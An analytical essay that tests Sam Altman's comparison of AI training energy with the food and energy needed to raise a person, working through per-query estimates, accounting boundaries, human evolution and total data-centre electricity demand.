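For the human programmer, Cheung and colleagues counted only the electricity used by a laptop drawing 4 W, and nothing for her body, home or journey to work. A thin laptop doing light work can draw that little, but Tomlinson and colleagues assumed 75 W for their laptop.

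### Training on one side only

Cheung and colleagues assumed 11 Wh for each GPT-4 query, including 8.8 Wh for a share of training. That is as much electricity as their laptop uses in 2 hours 45 minutes. They counted nothing for the programmer's education, so this is close to the comparison Altman called unfair. Removing the training share would divide the model's part of the total by five, reducing the range of 20 to 44 to roughly 4 to 9, and the person's total would still be lower.

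The 8.8 Wh also looks high for a popular model. Epoch AI put the power for training GPT-4 at 19 MW, which over an assumed 100 days would be about 46 GWh:

46 GWh ÷ 8.8 Wh = about 5 billion queries

By mid-2025 people were sending ChatGPT that many messages about every two days, though not all of them went to GPT-4. Researchers still find it hard to estimate each query's share of the training emissions. *(How) Do Large Language Models Understand High-Level Message Sequence Charts?* (2026) describes the tools for doing so as "very limited". It also cites its authors' earlier finding that AI emits about ten times as much as manual development.

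Tomlinson and colleagues also counted training for the AI but not for the human. Training makes up over 80 per cent of the AI's 2.2 g, but the AI's total was still lower than the human's. Ren and colleagues left out both the model's training and the writer's education, so their study is closest to the comparison Altman called fair.

### Exchanging the boundaries

To see whether the boundary decides the winner, we can apply each study's treatment of the person to the other's task. For programming, take an illustrative problem that needs an hour by hand, or 12 queries and 15 minutes of the programmer's time with AI. On the laptop-only boundary:

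by hand: 4 W × 1 hour = 4 Wh

with AI: 12 × 11 Wh + 4 W × 0.25 hours = 133 Wh

The ratio of 33 is near the middle of the published range. Now charge the programmer for her time at the American rate of 1.7 kg an hour, and convert the queries' electricity at 0.39 kg per kWh, the US average that Ren and colleagues used:

by hand: about 1,700 g

with AI: 430 g for her time + 51 g for the queries = about 480 g

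The result reverses, and the AI needs to save her only about two minutes to use less energy. For writing, the result changes in the person's favor. A 4 W laptop uses 3.3 Wh while its owner writes Tomlinson's 250-word page, less than the 11 Wh of one query.

| Task | Laptop only, at 4 W | Share of a US resident's emissions |
|---|---|---|
| Page, by hand | 3.3 Wh | 1,400 g |
| Page, with AI | 11 Wh | 33 g |
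| Programming problem, by hand | 4 Wh | 1,700 g |
| Programming problem, with AI | 133 Wh | 480 g |

The AI emits less on both tasks under Tomlinson's accounting boundary, and the person does under Cheung's. Tomlinson's method assigns about 1,700 g to an hour of human time and Cheung's assigns 1.6 g, a factor of roughly 1,100. Their figures for a query, 2.2 g and 4.3 g, differ only by a factor of two. The remaining difference is that the illustrative programming problem takes 12 queries for an hour of human work, while the page takes one query for 50 minutes.

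The comparison for writing a page also depends on the laptop's power, with the AI using less energy if the laptop draws more than about 13 W. Tomlinson and colleagues calculated that their 75 W laptop alone would emit 27 g, 12 times ChatGPT's total. The programming result depends less on the laptop. Even at 75 W, programming by hand uses only half as much energy as the laptop and AI queries use together.

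Newer energy figures narrow the gap between AI and people for chat but not for agents. At 0.34 Wh for a short answer, AI uses much less energy to write a page than even a 4 W laptop uses while a person writes one. With 12 such answers, the programming problem takes 5 Wh, close to the 4 Wh needed to solve it by hand. Bahi's figure of 150 Wh for a coding-agent task is enough energy to run the same laptop for more than 37 hours.

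A comparison that excludes problems the model can't solve leaves out the electricity used in failed attempts. If the programmer takes over those problems, each one causes about 2,200 g of emissions on the wider boundary, 480 g from the model's attempt and 1,700 g from the work by hand. The AI then saves emissions overall only if it solves more than about 28 per cent of the problems. On the 4 W boundary it doesn't save emissions at any success rate, because even successful queries use more electricity than the laptop.

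### Energy and carbon are different measures

Altman's claim was about energy, but the studies by Tomlinson and Cheung compare emissions. Emissions from electricity are the energy used multiplied by the carbon intensity of the supply, which is the carbon dioxide emitted per kilowatt-hour. *Engineering Sustainable Agents* (2026), a comparison of AI agents for software developers, points out that a carbon figure calculated with a fixed intensity adds no information to the energy figure.

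Comparing carbon emissions can give a very different result from comparing energy use when the power sources differ. Tomlinson and colleagues give 1,287 MWh and 552 tonnes of emissions for training GPT-3, and 433 MWh and 50.5 tonnes for BLOOM, an open model of similar size. Training BLOOM used a third of the energy but emitted less than a tenth as much carbon, largely because its developers trained it in France, where most electricity is nuclear. If the data centre in the programming example cut its carbon intensity by 90 per cent and the laptop stayed on the ordinary grid, the ratio of 33 would fall to about 3.5, with no change in electricity use.

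A person's emissions are harder to convert back into energy. The 15 tonnes a year include petrol, heating fuel and other sources that emit different amounts per unit of energy, so Tomlinson's 1,400 g doesn't correspond to a specific number of kilowatt-hours, and the study supports Altman's claim only indirectly.

Ren and colleagues report both measures, but with different boundaries. Their energy figure covers household electricity, while their carbon figure covers emissions from all the electricity a country generates per person, including what factories and offices use. Applying the household boundary to both gives:

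US: 4,437 kWh × 0.39 kg = 1,730 kg a year, or 330 g per page

India: 349 kWh × 0.716 kg = 250 kg a year, or 48 g per page

Producing a page with Llama emits 15 g, including an allowance for making the hardware. The ratio therefore falls from 53 to 22 for the US and from 13 to about 3 for India. Ren and colleagues warn that larger models could use more energy than human labour, especially in India. This is easy to imagine for a coding agent, since 150 Wh equals nearly four hours of household electricity for an Indian but only 18 minutes for an American.

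### Comparisons with current agents

Recent research measures the AI in more detail than the person. In 2025, Olin-Ammentorp compared the energy per word of language models and ordinary speech, but neither had a task to complete. Zeke Hausfather published logs of his own heavy use of a current coding agent in The Climate Brink's *The real energy use of agentic AI* (2026), but they don't show how long the work would have taken him alone. In eight weeks he typed 1,138 prompts, which set off over 14,000 calls to the model. He estimates that a year at this rate would use 1.1 MWh and emit 370 kg of CO₂e on the average American grid.

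By his figures, the agent averages 550 Wh of electricity and 185 g of emissions an hour over 2,000 working hours. That adds 11 per cent to Tomlinson's figure of 1.7 kg an hour for the person, so emissions per piece of work fall if he gets more than 11 per cent more done. If only the electricity used by the agent and his roughly 50 W laptop is counted, he would need to do 12 times as much work to break even, or almost 140 times as much with Cheung's 4 W laptop.

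A good new study would randomly assign the same tasks to people working alone and people using a current agent, and record how long each takes, including time spent on instructions and checking. It would use independent tests to judge which results are good enough. These tests matter because, as *Energy per Successful Goal* (2026) explains, agent software records whether a run finished, not whether it succeeded. If an agent finishes every run but gets every answer wrong, its energy per completed run can still look reasonable, even though it has no meaningful energy per success.

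The choice of unit can even change which of two versions of the same model appears to use less energy. *Measuring the Energy Cost of Completing Tasks with Quantized Language-Model Agents* (2026) tested agents on a database query summarising sales by type of customer. Storing the model's parameters less precisely, in 4 bits instead of 8, reduced the energy per token but raised the energy per completed task. The measurements covered the agent's tools and waiting time as well as the model.

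The electricity readings should cover whole servers. The graphics chips used only 55 to 59 per cent of the electricity on the machine that Luo and colleagues metered, so a study that metered only the chips would miss over two fifths of the total. The servers should also handle many users at once, as commercial ones do, which probably requires a provider's cooperation. *Engineering Sustainable Agents* recommends reporting energy use on a fixed hardware platform, with a carbon estimate that states the assumed carbon intensity, and highlighting the configurations that use the most energy rather than the average.

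For the person, the study should publish working hours and the measured power of her equipment before adding anything for food, housing or travel. *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* (2026), a framework for companies, notes that there is no agreed unit for comparing AI's emissions. There is also no agreed boundary for what to count for a human worker. Readers could use the published hours to count a 4 W laptop, a 100 W body or a share of national emissions, and see whether the choice changes the winner.

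## Counting human evolution and inherited knowledge

In New Delhi, Altman added the hundred billion people who have ever lived to one person's 20 years of food. His per-answer comparison doesn't need them, but anyone who took him to be comparing upbringing with training might want to count their energy too. Suppose they lived for 25 years on average and ate 2,000 kcal a day, or 0.85 MWh a year:

100 billion people × 25 years × 0.85 MWh = about 2.1 trillion MWh, or 2.1 million TWh

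2.1 million TWh ÷ 310 GWh = about 7 million training runs the size of Grok 4's

The 8.2 billion people alive today would take about 300 years to eat that much. If we include the total in the energy used to raise a person but not in the energy used to train an AI, producing one educated adult takes millions of times more energy than training a frontier model.

### How many people, and how long they lived

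Altman's head count is reasonable. The Population Reference Bureau (PRB), a demographic research organisation, estimates that 117 billion people have ever been born. PRB's *How Many People Have Ever Lived on Earth?* starts with two people in 190,000 BCE, assumes steady growth between rough population figures for later dates, and applies a birth rate to each period. The result depends on the method. Scientific American's *How Many People Have Ever Lived on Earth?* uses older PRB data that start about 50,000 years ago, and gets 93 billion from one calculation and over 140 billion from a simpler one. *The scope of human experience* (Fabiano and Clare, 2023) found published estimates from 46 to 117 billion.

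Lifespan looks like a bigger source of doubt. PRB thinks life expectancy at birth was only about 10 years for most of history, which would reduce the total for 100 billion people to 0.85 million TWh. Fabiano and Clare call this implausibly low, since hunter-gatherers live over 30 years on average. At 35 years, the total would be 3.0 million TWh.

However, a population whose members die young needs more births to maintain its numbers, so the short lifespans in PRB's figures partly explain its high head count. The food energy depends on how many people were alive in each year. Dividing PRB's births in each period by that period's birth rate and adding the results gives about 2 trillion life-years, where a life-year is one person living for one year.

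Fabiano and Clare multiply the same births by longer lives and get 3.7 trillion life-years, including years that people now alive have yet to live. Their figure for 8000 BCE to 1 CE is 1.2 trillion, which implies an average population of 150 million. PRB's growth curve for that period, from 5 million to 300 million people, averages about 72 million. The 3.7 trillion is therefore probably too high, although PRB says that assuming steady growth may underestimate early populations. Eukaryote Writes Blog's *The funnel of human experience* (2018) gives a lower figure of 1.65 trillion life-years since 50,000 BCE.

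| Basis | Life-years | Food energy | Grok 4 training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population since 50,000 BCE | 1.65 trillion | 1.4 million TWh | 4.5 million |
| PRB births divided by birth rates | about 2 trillion | 1.7 million TWh | 5.5 million |
| 100 billion people living 25 years | 2.5 trillion | 2.1 million TWh | 7 million |
| PRB births multiplied by longer lives | 3.7 trillion | 3.1 million TWh | 10 million |

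These estimates differ by a factor of about two at most, but they begin with modern humans. PRB dates the oldest hominins, the human branch of the ape family, to as early as 7 million BCE. If an average of 100,000 of them were alive at any time since then, eating as much as we do, they would add 0.6 million TWh. An average of a million would add 6 million TWh, nearly three times the total for the hundred billion. Hominins had ancestors too, so how far back the count goes can affect the total more than anything in the table.

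### Whether AI has the same ancestors

To count this energy against people alone, someone would have to argue roughly as follows:

1. Human intelligence depends on the people who lived before.
2. Whatever a product depends on belongs in its energy cost.
3. AI does not carry this cost.

Altman said only that humans depend on earlier people. His listeners would have to infer the rest of the argument, including the false claim that the energy those people used shouldn't also count toward AI. Language models learn from text that people wrote, in languages that people developed over thousands of years. People also worked out the mathematics, designed the chips and built the power stations. Tom's Hardware made this objection, asking whether AI's total should also include the energy used in human evolution and the Renaissance. It added that "Aliens didn't provide the blueprints for ENIAC", an early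 electronic computer.

Under the principle about dependence, a model depends on human evolution even though it has no genes and arguably uses only the part of the past that somebody wrote down. Nobody could have written anything without a human brain, and the principle makes no exception for indirect causes. If it did, most of the hundred billion people would also be excluded from the human total, because their influence on anyone now alive is just as indirect.

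The principle is also too broad. People had to evolve and invent writing before anyone could make a pencil, so by the same reasoning, making a pencil takes 2.1 million TWh. The same full amount would be added to every human product, so it can't help anyone choose between two of them.

### Three ways to charge for a shared past

Suppose we count the energy used over the whole past on both sides. One person then takes 2.1 million TWh plus 17 MWh, and Grok 4 takes 2.1 million TWh plus 310 GWh. The ratio between them falls from 18,000 to 1.0000001, but the difference remains almost exactly 310 GWh, which power stations would still have to supply.

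Assigning all the energy of the human past to each person or model also produces strange results when we divide by the number of answers. A person who gives 960,000 five-minute answers in a career would have 2.2 TWh assigned to each, while a model that answers a billion messages a day for a year would have 5.8 MWh assigned to each. The model looks 380,000 times better simply because it gives more answers. And if we assign the whole past to every living person, we count the same energy 8.2 billion times.

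Equal shares among the living avoid this multiple counting:

2.1 trillion MWh ÷ 8.2 billion people = about 260 MWh each

This is 15 times the 17 MWh a person eats by the age of 20. Adding the two reduces Grok 4's training energy from the equivalent of 18,000 people to about 1,100. The rule helps AI more when we compare answers. It would add 270 Wh to the 53 Wh for each of the person's five-minute answers, so a model would make up for its training energy after about 1 billion answers instead of 6 billion.

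The model's total should also include some of the past energy assigned to the people who built it. If a thousand engineers each spent two years of a 40-year career on the model, 5 per cent of their shares would add 13 GWh, which is small next to the 310 GWh. A larger weakness is that dividing the past energy only among people alive today is arbitrary, since people not yet born will also inherit what it helped produce. The hundred billion people counted also ate mainly to live their own lives rather than to make ours possible.

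The remaining option is to leave out energy that has already been used. This is the right rule for any decision that is still open, because no present choice can change past energy use. Nobody has to repeat human evolution to raise another child or train another model. The 310 GWh used to train Grok 4 would also be left out, but the next model will need new electricity for training and the next child will need 20 years of food.

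| How the past is charged | One person to age 20 | Training Grok 4 | Model's total ÷ person's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 17 MWh | 310 GWh | 18,000 |
| Equal shares, with 13 GWh for the model's engineers | about 276 MWh | 323 GWh | about 1,200 |
| In full to both | 2.1 million TWh + 17 MWh | 2.1 million TWh + 310 GWh | 1.0000001 |
| In full to the person only | 2.1 million TWh + 17 MWh | 310 GWh | about 1 ÷ 7 million |

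Only the last row makes training look cheaper than upbringing, and it depends on the false premise.

### Genes and culture

Altman's hundred billion people learned to avoid predators and also to "figure out science". Some of what helps a child survive is passed on through genes, while science is passed on through teaching and books. AI also has access to much of that taught and written knowledge, since models train on more text than any person could read. Only genetic inheritance, then, could justify adding extra energy to the human side of the comparison.

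The number of people who have ever lived is a poor measure of that genetic inheritance. Evolution works by generations, as Eukaryote Writes Blog points out, and a larger population produces more mutations without adding generations. By PRB's figures, about 108 billion of the 117 billion were born after 8000 BCE, when modern humans had already existed for over 180,000 years. Evolution has continued since then, but at 25 years to a generation, roughly 7,300 of the 7,700 generations since 190,000 BCE came before that date.

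Most of the 2.1 million TWh therefore fed people who came after nearly all of that evolution, and whose main contribution to us was cultural. The earlier people account for far less:

9 billion births ÷ 0.08 births per person per year = about 112 billion life-years

112 billion life-years × 0.85 MWh = about 95,000 TWh

Divided among everyone alive today, this is 12 MWh per person, less than the energy in the food a person eats by age 20. If we include 7 million years of hominins and assume 100,000 were alive at a time, each person's share rises to about 84 MWh. Training Grok 4 would still take as much energy as producing 3,000 people.

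### How evolution helps children learn

The best argument for including the genes is that children learn language from remarkably few words. If evolution prepared their brains to do this, the 17 MWh is low partly because children inherit from earlier generations some of what a model has to learn, and comparing that figure with a model's whole training would unfairly favor the human.

People hear far fewer words than language models are trained on. *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning* (Frank, 2026) puts children's input at between 100,000 and a million words a month, or at most 30 to 40 million by age three. Estimates collected in *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* (2026) range from 6 to 60 million by age five. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) puts the total at around 100 million by age 13, and *The Holistic Storage of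 Verb+Up Phrases in Text-based and Audio-based Language Models* (2026) gives 350 million for a person of college age.

Frank writes that even openly released models now routinely train on trillions of words. A trillion words is about 2,900 times what the college student has encountered. Small models also need a lot of text. *Reading Without a Reader* describes a model with 160 million parameters that scored 74 per cent on a grammar test, where guessing would give about 50, after processing the equivalent of 230 billion words.

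Children's word learning also accelerates over time. Frank compared their vocabulary growth with that of language models and found no such acceleration in the models, even when they trained on speech addressed to children. *Baby Scale* (2026) trained models on transcripts of what individual children heard between the ages of 6 and 36 months. The models improved acceptably on grammar as they received more data, but did less well on meaning and knowledge of the world than models trained on artificially generated text. Children evidently have abilities, or receive information along with the words, that these models lack.

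Evolution need not explain the whole gap between children and language models. A toddler who hears "cup" can usually see one, pick it up and get a response from an adult, whereas a language model gets only the text. *Reading Without a Reader* therefore treats its comparison as illustrative. Frank offers children's increasingly efficient learning as a possible explanation for the gap, which leaves open how much of that efficiency is innate.

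Kotar and Tuckute (2025), in *Model Connectomes*, tested whether inheritance could help a model in a similar way. They trained a small language model on about 3 billion words, removed the 20 per cent of its connections with the smallest weights, and kept only whether each remaining connection was positive or negative. After six such generations, about a quarter of the connections remained. A new model then started with this wiring and learned from 75 million words, roughly what a child hears by age ten.

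It predicted unseen text better than an ordinary model trained on the same 75 million words, and much better than one with equally sparse random wiring. A larger version, with 109 million connections left after pruning, about matched an ordinary 124-million-parameter model trained on the full 3 billion words, so inherited wiring can replace a lot of experience.

However, the inheritance took 42,000 training steps over six generations to produce, compared with 2,000 for the final model's "childhood". This supports Altman's point that learning can look efficient when it builds on earlier generations' training. But Kotar and Tuckute don't claim to reproduce biological evolution, and their model's ancestors learned from the same kind of web text as the model itself, whereas human ancestors had no comparable preparation for modern education.

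### How much computation evolution took

A full account of the genetic inheritance would have to go back past the hominins to the first animals with nervous systems. Nobody has a reliable energy total for that, but AI forecasters have estimated the computation, hoping to learn how hard it would be to create human-level AI by imitating evolution. In a passage quoted by Sempere (2022), in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, the forecaster Ajeya Cotra assumes that the average ancestor had about as much brainpower as a nematode, a tiny worm, and that 10²¹ such creatures were alive at any time:

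10²⁵ calculations per second × 10¹⁶ seconds = 10⁴¹ calculations

This is 200 trillion times Epoch AI's figure of 5 × 10²⁶ for training Grok 4. The food eaten by the hundred billion people held only as much energy as 7 million Grok 4 training runs. Sempere objects that even Cotra's figure is incomplete, because it covers the animals' brains but not the computation needed to simulate the environment they evolved in.

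Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, estimated how fast a computer must be to simulate a billion years of neural evolution in one year. They started from a deliberately high figure of 10²⁴ insect neurons alive at a time, multiplied it by ten to include other animals, and got 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴ calculations per second, depending on how much detail a simulated neuron needs. Their printed inputs seem to give about 10³⁴ for the lower end. Over the year, the published range is 3 × 10³⁸ to 3 × 10⁵¹ calculations, which includes Cotra's estimate but spans 13 orders of magnitude.

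Shulman and Bostrom add that engineers could skip much of the evolutionary process, because evolution also had to produce the chemistry of living cells and immune systems that resist parasites, and it often selected for things other than intelligence. They say this could reduce the computation needed by 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude. That range is so wide that any energy figure for the part of evolution that matters for intelligence would be close to arbitrary. These counts of calculations also don't convert into watt-hours, since a computer imitating a worm's nervous system uses a different amount of energy from the worm.

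### The research that models inherit

AI models also build on earlier work. Researchers try many designs and training methods, keep the ones that work, and use them in the next model. Chip designers do the same with hardware. A new model benefits from this trial and selection much as a child benefits from evolution, and the model's own training energy doesn't include the energy used for that earlier work.

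Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, which looks back at Cotra's forecast, reports that better methods have made computation about three times as effective each year, whereas Cotra had expected an improvement of roughly 30 per cent. At the faster rate, five years of research reduce the computation needed for a given result by a factor of about 240. Grok 4's 310 GWh is low because it builds on earlier research, much as the child's 17 MWh is low because the child inherits the results of evolution.

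In energy, though, this history is tiny compared with ours. Experiments and failed runs might bring Grok 4's total to five times its final run, or 1,550 GWh. If a developer's energy use triples every year, all its earlier years together add only half as much again:

1/3 + 1/9 + 1/27 + ... = 1/2

1,550 GWh × 1.5 = about 2,300 GWh, or 2.3 TWh

Adding rival developers and decades of chip-making would raise the figure a good deal, but it would have to grow almost a millionfold to reach 2.1 million TWh. Someone defending Altman could therefore say that AI's own "evolution" has used far less energy than human evolution. But people with evolved brains and long educations developed AI, so it needed human evolution as well as its own history of research.

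Research has also not given models a child's ability to learn from few words. The threefold yearly improvement is in computation, and models still train on trillions of words. Evolution may well explain why children need so many fewer, and therefore why their education takes so little energy. But a child inherits that ability without any further evolution, just as a new copy of a trained model needs no further training.

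## Energy that people would use anyway, and AI's total demand

Most of the food energy on the human side of Altman's comparison, like the energy that earlier generations used, is irrelevant to whether to use AI for a task today. A person eats about 2,000 kcal a day whether she answers a question herself or has ChatGPT answer it.

Avoidable energy is energy that would not be used if nobody did the task or if somebody did it another way. A person's body uses 100 Wh during an hour at her desk. Based on Jamadar and colleagues' estimate, hard thinking accounts for only about 1 Wh of that, and the other 99 Wh keep her alive. Break-even times include all 100 Wh, so they measure the energy that goes with an hour of her time, not the energy AI saves by taking over the hour's work.

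The AI's electricity, by contrast, is nearly all avoidable. Chips process questions in batches, so one extra question may add less electricity than the average question uses. But companies buy chips and power for the traffic they expect, so the per-question average is a fair guide to what millions of extra questions add.

### Three cases

Suppose a coding agent uses 150 Wh on a job that would have taken a programmer an hour, and she spends the hour on other desk work. She and her laptop use the same 130 Wh they would have used without the agent, so the agent adds 150 Wh to total energy use. A reasoning answer that uses 4.7 Wh also raises the total, by 4.7 Wh, although the break-even method would count it as a saving of 125 Wh.

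How she spends the hour can affect energy use far more than the AI does. If she drives 10 km, an ordinary car burns petrol containing about 6 kWh, or 40 times the energy the agent used. The studies that assign a share of a worker's yearly emissions to each page she writes don't measure savings either, since most of those emissions continue when a model writes the page.

Other questions would have gone unanswered without AI. Someone on a bus wonders why flamingos are pink, asks a chatbot because it is easy, and would otherwise have forgotten about it by the next stop. The model adds 0.34 Wh and replaces no human work, so there is nothing to compare with the 12-second break-even time. Nobody seems to know how common such questions are. Most ChatGPT use has nothing to do with work, but some of it must replace web searches or asking a friend. If half of the 2.5 billion daily messages in mid-2025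 were of this kind, they would use:

1.25 billion × 0.34 Wh × 365 days = about 155 GWh a year

That is half the electricity used in Grok 4's final training run. Agents can do the same on a larger scale by writing programs that nobody would have paid a programmer to write.

AI can save energy when it shortens the time that equipment is on. A Slashdot commenter defends Altman on these grounds, arguing that a person would probably do the work at a computer anyway and take much longer. This is right for the email declining an invitation. Writing it unaided takes five minutes on a 30 W laptop, which uses 2.5 Wh. Instructing the model and checking its draft takes 90 seconds, in which the laptop uses 0.75 Wh and the model 0.34 Wh. The saving is 1.4 Wh if the draft is usable and the writer then closes the laptop.

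The argument is much weaker for agents. To save 150 Wh, an agent has to reduce the use of a 30 W laptop by five hours, or of a 150 W desktop computer and monitors by one hour. Programmers also tend to leave their computers on while an agent works.

Offices offer larger savings, but these are harder to achieve. If we assume that lighting, heating and cooling take 500 W per desk, closing a 20-desk office an hour early saves 10 kWh, enough for 67 agent tasks. One person leaving early saves almost none of that, because the lights stay on for everyone else and she may turn up the heating at home.

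| What the AI does | Energy saved | Energy added by the AI |
|---|---|---|
| An hour's programming, after which the programmer does other desk work | none | 150 Wh |
| Answers a question nobody would have pursued | none | 0.34 Wh |
| Drafts an email, after which the writer closes her laptop | 1.75 Wh | 0.34 Wh |
| Cuts an hour from the use of a desktop computer and monitors | 150 Wh | 150 Wh |

### The value of the freed hour

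A defender of AI would reply that an hour of a skilled person's time is worth a great deal more than a few watt-hours. It usually is. If a reasoning answer lets the programmer finish two jobs in the hour she used to need for one, the energy per job falls by almost half:

without AI: 130 Wh for one job

with AI: (130 Wh + 4.7 Wh) ÷ 2 = 67 Wh per job

But the total has risen by 4.7 Wh. She has produced more with slightly more energy, which is a good reason to use AI. If she would have done both jobs anyway, the AI saves her an hour of laptop use, or 30 Wh, but none of the energy in her food.

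Extra output tends to require extra energy, too. *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, from the International Energy Agency (IEA), estimates that economic growth due to AI could raise the world's energy demand by 1 to 4 per cent in 2035. The effect is fairly small because much of that growth would be in office-based services in rich countries, where extra output takes less energy.

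AI might also reduce energy use elsewhere. According to the IEA, well-documented uses of AI could save 13 exajoules a year by 2035, or about 3,600 TWh, if companies overcome the barriers to adopting them. That is more than seven times what all data centres used in 2025. But the savings depend on things like better-run factories, not on people doing less thinking, and Ostrovsky points out that many would come from older kinds of machine learning rather than the language models behind chatbots.

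Savings of this kind may not be enough to offset the emissions AI adds. *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* (Ye, Tol and Wang, 2026) adds AI to DICE, a widely used model of the economy and the climate. In its more modest scenario, AI helps growth about as much as earlier information technology did and raises the world's carbon dioxide emissions in 2100 from 61.8 billion tonnes to 76.2 billion. Extra economic output adds 12.8 billion tonnes and computing adds 9.9 billion, which implies that AI's energy-saving uses offset only about 8 billion. These results for 2100 come from a simple model that assumes weak climate policy throughout, so I would put little weight on the exact tonnages. The more useful finding is that extra output can matter as much as computing.

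### The objection to counting a childhood as a cost

Even if a company replaces an employee entirely, it saves only the energy used for her desk and her commute, because she still has to eat. Her food energy would be saved only if she didn't exist. Altman didn't suggest this, but the implication helps explain why his remark about efficiency alarmed so many people.

Sridhar Vembu, chief scientist at the Indian software company Zoho, responded that he did not want to see technology equated with human beings. In the post, quoted by MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, he says he works for a world where "we don't allow technology to dominate our lives" and where it should "quietly recede into the background". One Foot Tsunami's *More Robotic Than the Robots* (2026) more bluntly questions whether Altman realises that "training humans" is "rather the point of our existence". Matteo Wong of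 The Atlantic, whose essay is also online as Kritik Bakis' *Sam Altman Is Losing His Grip on Humanity* (2026), objects that living means struggling, risking failure and sometimes wandering "in search of wonder and beauty".

Johar objects that comparing the two kinds of training requires us to redescribe the person as "a capability formation system whose worth becomes legible through outputs". The columnist in The Irish Times calls this a category error and says it leads to an unpleasant conclusion. If AI turns resources into results more efficiently than people do, it seems to make sense to give the resources to AI.

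The usual answer is that comparing the energy two things use doesn't show which is worth more. A cyclist uses less energy per kilometre than a walker, but that doesn't mean cyclists matter more than walkers. The columnist's conclusion follows from Altman's claim only if we add the premise that resources should go wherever they yield the most output. Altman didn't state that premise, and anyone who thinks the output is there for the sake of people should reject it. It also wouldn't consistently favour AI, since training a frontier model takes far more energy than feeding a child to adulthood.

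I think this answer works against the charge that Altman ranked machines above people, but less well against the complaint about food. Counting 20 years of meals as energy used to get smart treats them as an input to later answers, when parents feed children mainly because children need to eat. Landymore makes a similar point, that the resources people consume at least keep someone fed or warm. This moral objection agrees with the arithmetic of avoidable energy, because children would eat those meals whether or not they grew up to answer questions.

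### All people and all data centres

Wong also argues that the food is a distraction, because the real concern is AI's contribution to climate change. That depends on total energy use, which Altman accepted as a fair subject for concern. At 2,000 kcal a day, everyone now alive uses:

8.2 billion people × 97 W = about 800 GW

800 GW × 8,760 hours = about 7,000 TWh a year

Ostrovsky puts AI's power use in mid-2026 at tens of gigawatts worldwide, comparable to New York state's peak demand. At an illustrative 30 GW, AI uses about 4 per cent as much power as all human bodies combined. In the United States, AI accounts for a few per cent of electricity use, compared with 12 per cent for air conditioning.

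The IEA estimates that all data centres, including those that handle email, video and banking, used 485 TWh of electricity in 2025, 17 per cent more than in 2024. The figure of 415 TWh that often appears in news reports, including TechSpot's, matches their use in 2024. Earlier in 2026 the agency expected data centres to use 950 TWh in 2030. *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030* (Kitson, 2026) reports that the agency's latest World Energy Outlook raises this to about 1,000 TWh.

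| | Average power | Energy in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Food for everyone alive | 800 GW | 7,000 TWh |
| Everyone's brain, at 20 W | 164 GW | 1,400 TWh |
| AI in mid-2026, if it uses 30 GW | 30 GW | 260 TWh |
| All data centres, 2025 | 55 GW | 485 TWh |
| All data centres, 2030 (projected) | 114 GW | 1,000 TWh |

By 2030, data centres could use about 70 per cent as much energy as all human brains, though the table again compares electricity with food. The projected increase of 515 TWh is equivalent to the food of about 600 million more people, and it is in addition to the food people would eat anyway. The total amount people eat will change little by then, because the population grows by less than 1 per cent a year.

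The 2030 figure could be too high or too low. Ostrovsky calculates that AI data centres in the United States alone could need 100 GW by the end of the decade if present trends continue. That is almost as much as the IEA expects all the world's data centres to use on average. The IEA thinks shortages of chips, grid connections and electrical equipment make such rapid growth less likely before 2030, but that demand could be higher afterwards.

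### Why the total rises while answers need less energy

The energy used per AI task has fallen at least tenfold a year recently, according to the IEA, which calls the rate unprecedented in the history of energy. Yet AI-focused data centres used 50 per cent more electricity in 2025 than in 2024. Taking both figures at face value, they did far more work:

1.5 times the electricity × 10 times the work per unit = 15 times the work

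Leading AI companies reported that their active users roughly tripled over the year, so each user would account for five times as much work as before. This estimate is rough, because the electricity also covers training and a "task" is not a fixed unit, but it shows how much use must grow to outweigh a tenfold improvement.

People also moved on to more demanding tasks. The IEA notes that video generation, reasoning and agents can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple text answer. By Bahi's figures an agent task takes about 440 times as much. Suppose someone sends a chatbot 1,000 short questions at 0.34 Wh each. A year later every kind of task takes half as much energy, and she sends the same 1,000 questions but also gives an agent three jobs:

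before: 1,000 × 0.34 Wh = 340 Wh

after: 1,000 × 0.17 Wh + 3 × 75 Wh = 395 Wh

Her total energy use and her average per request have both risen by 16 per cent, although each kind of task has become twice as efficient.

Economists call it a rebound effect when greater efficiency makes something cheaper and people respond by using more of it. Some of AI's growth is probably a rebound effect, but models have also become more capable, and people would have wanted to use them more even without the efficiency gains. Ostrovsky argues that efficiency savings have gone into much larger models, which then attract more customers. The figures for 2025 and 2026 don't show how much of the growth came from each cause.

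Growth has continued in 2026. The IEA's satellite tracking shows that the capacity of the most advanced AI data centres has more than tripled in 18 months, slightly faster than doubling every year. The IEA also expects the largest technology companies to increase their capital spending by 75 per cent in 2026, from more than $400 billion in 2025. Much of that money is for data centres that will use electricity for years.

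Ordinary questions account for remarkably little of the total. Even at 4.3 billion messages a day, the rate estimated above for ChatGPT in September 2026, they would use:

4.3 billion × 0.34 Wh × 365 days = about 0.5 TWh a year

This is about 0.1 per cent of what data centres used in 2025. The IEA calculates that replacing every conventional internet search with a simple AI query would take less than 4 TWh a year. So Altman could be right about how much energy a typical answer uses, but that figure would be almost no help in working out how many power stations AI needs.

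Emissions depend on the source of the electricity as well as the amount. Kitson reports that the IEA expects natural gas to supply around 60 per cent of the electricity for American data centres by 2030, while renewables supply about 70 per cent in the European Union. Worldwide, each kilowatt-hour that data centres use would cause about 15 per cent less carbon dioxide than now, but their electricity use would double, so their emissions would still rise by 70 per cent.
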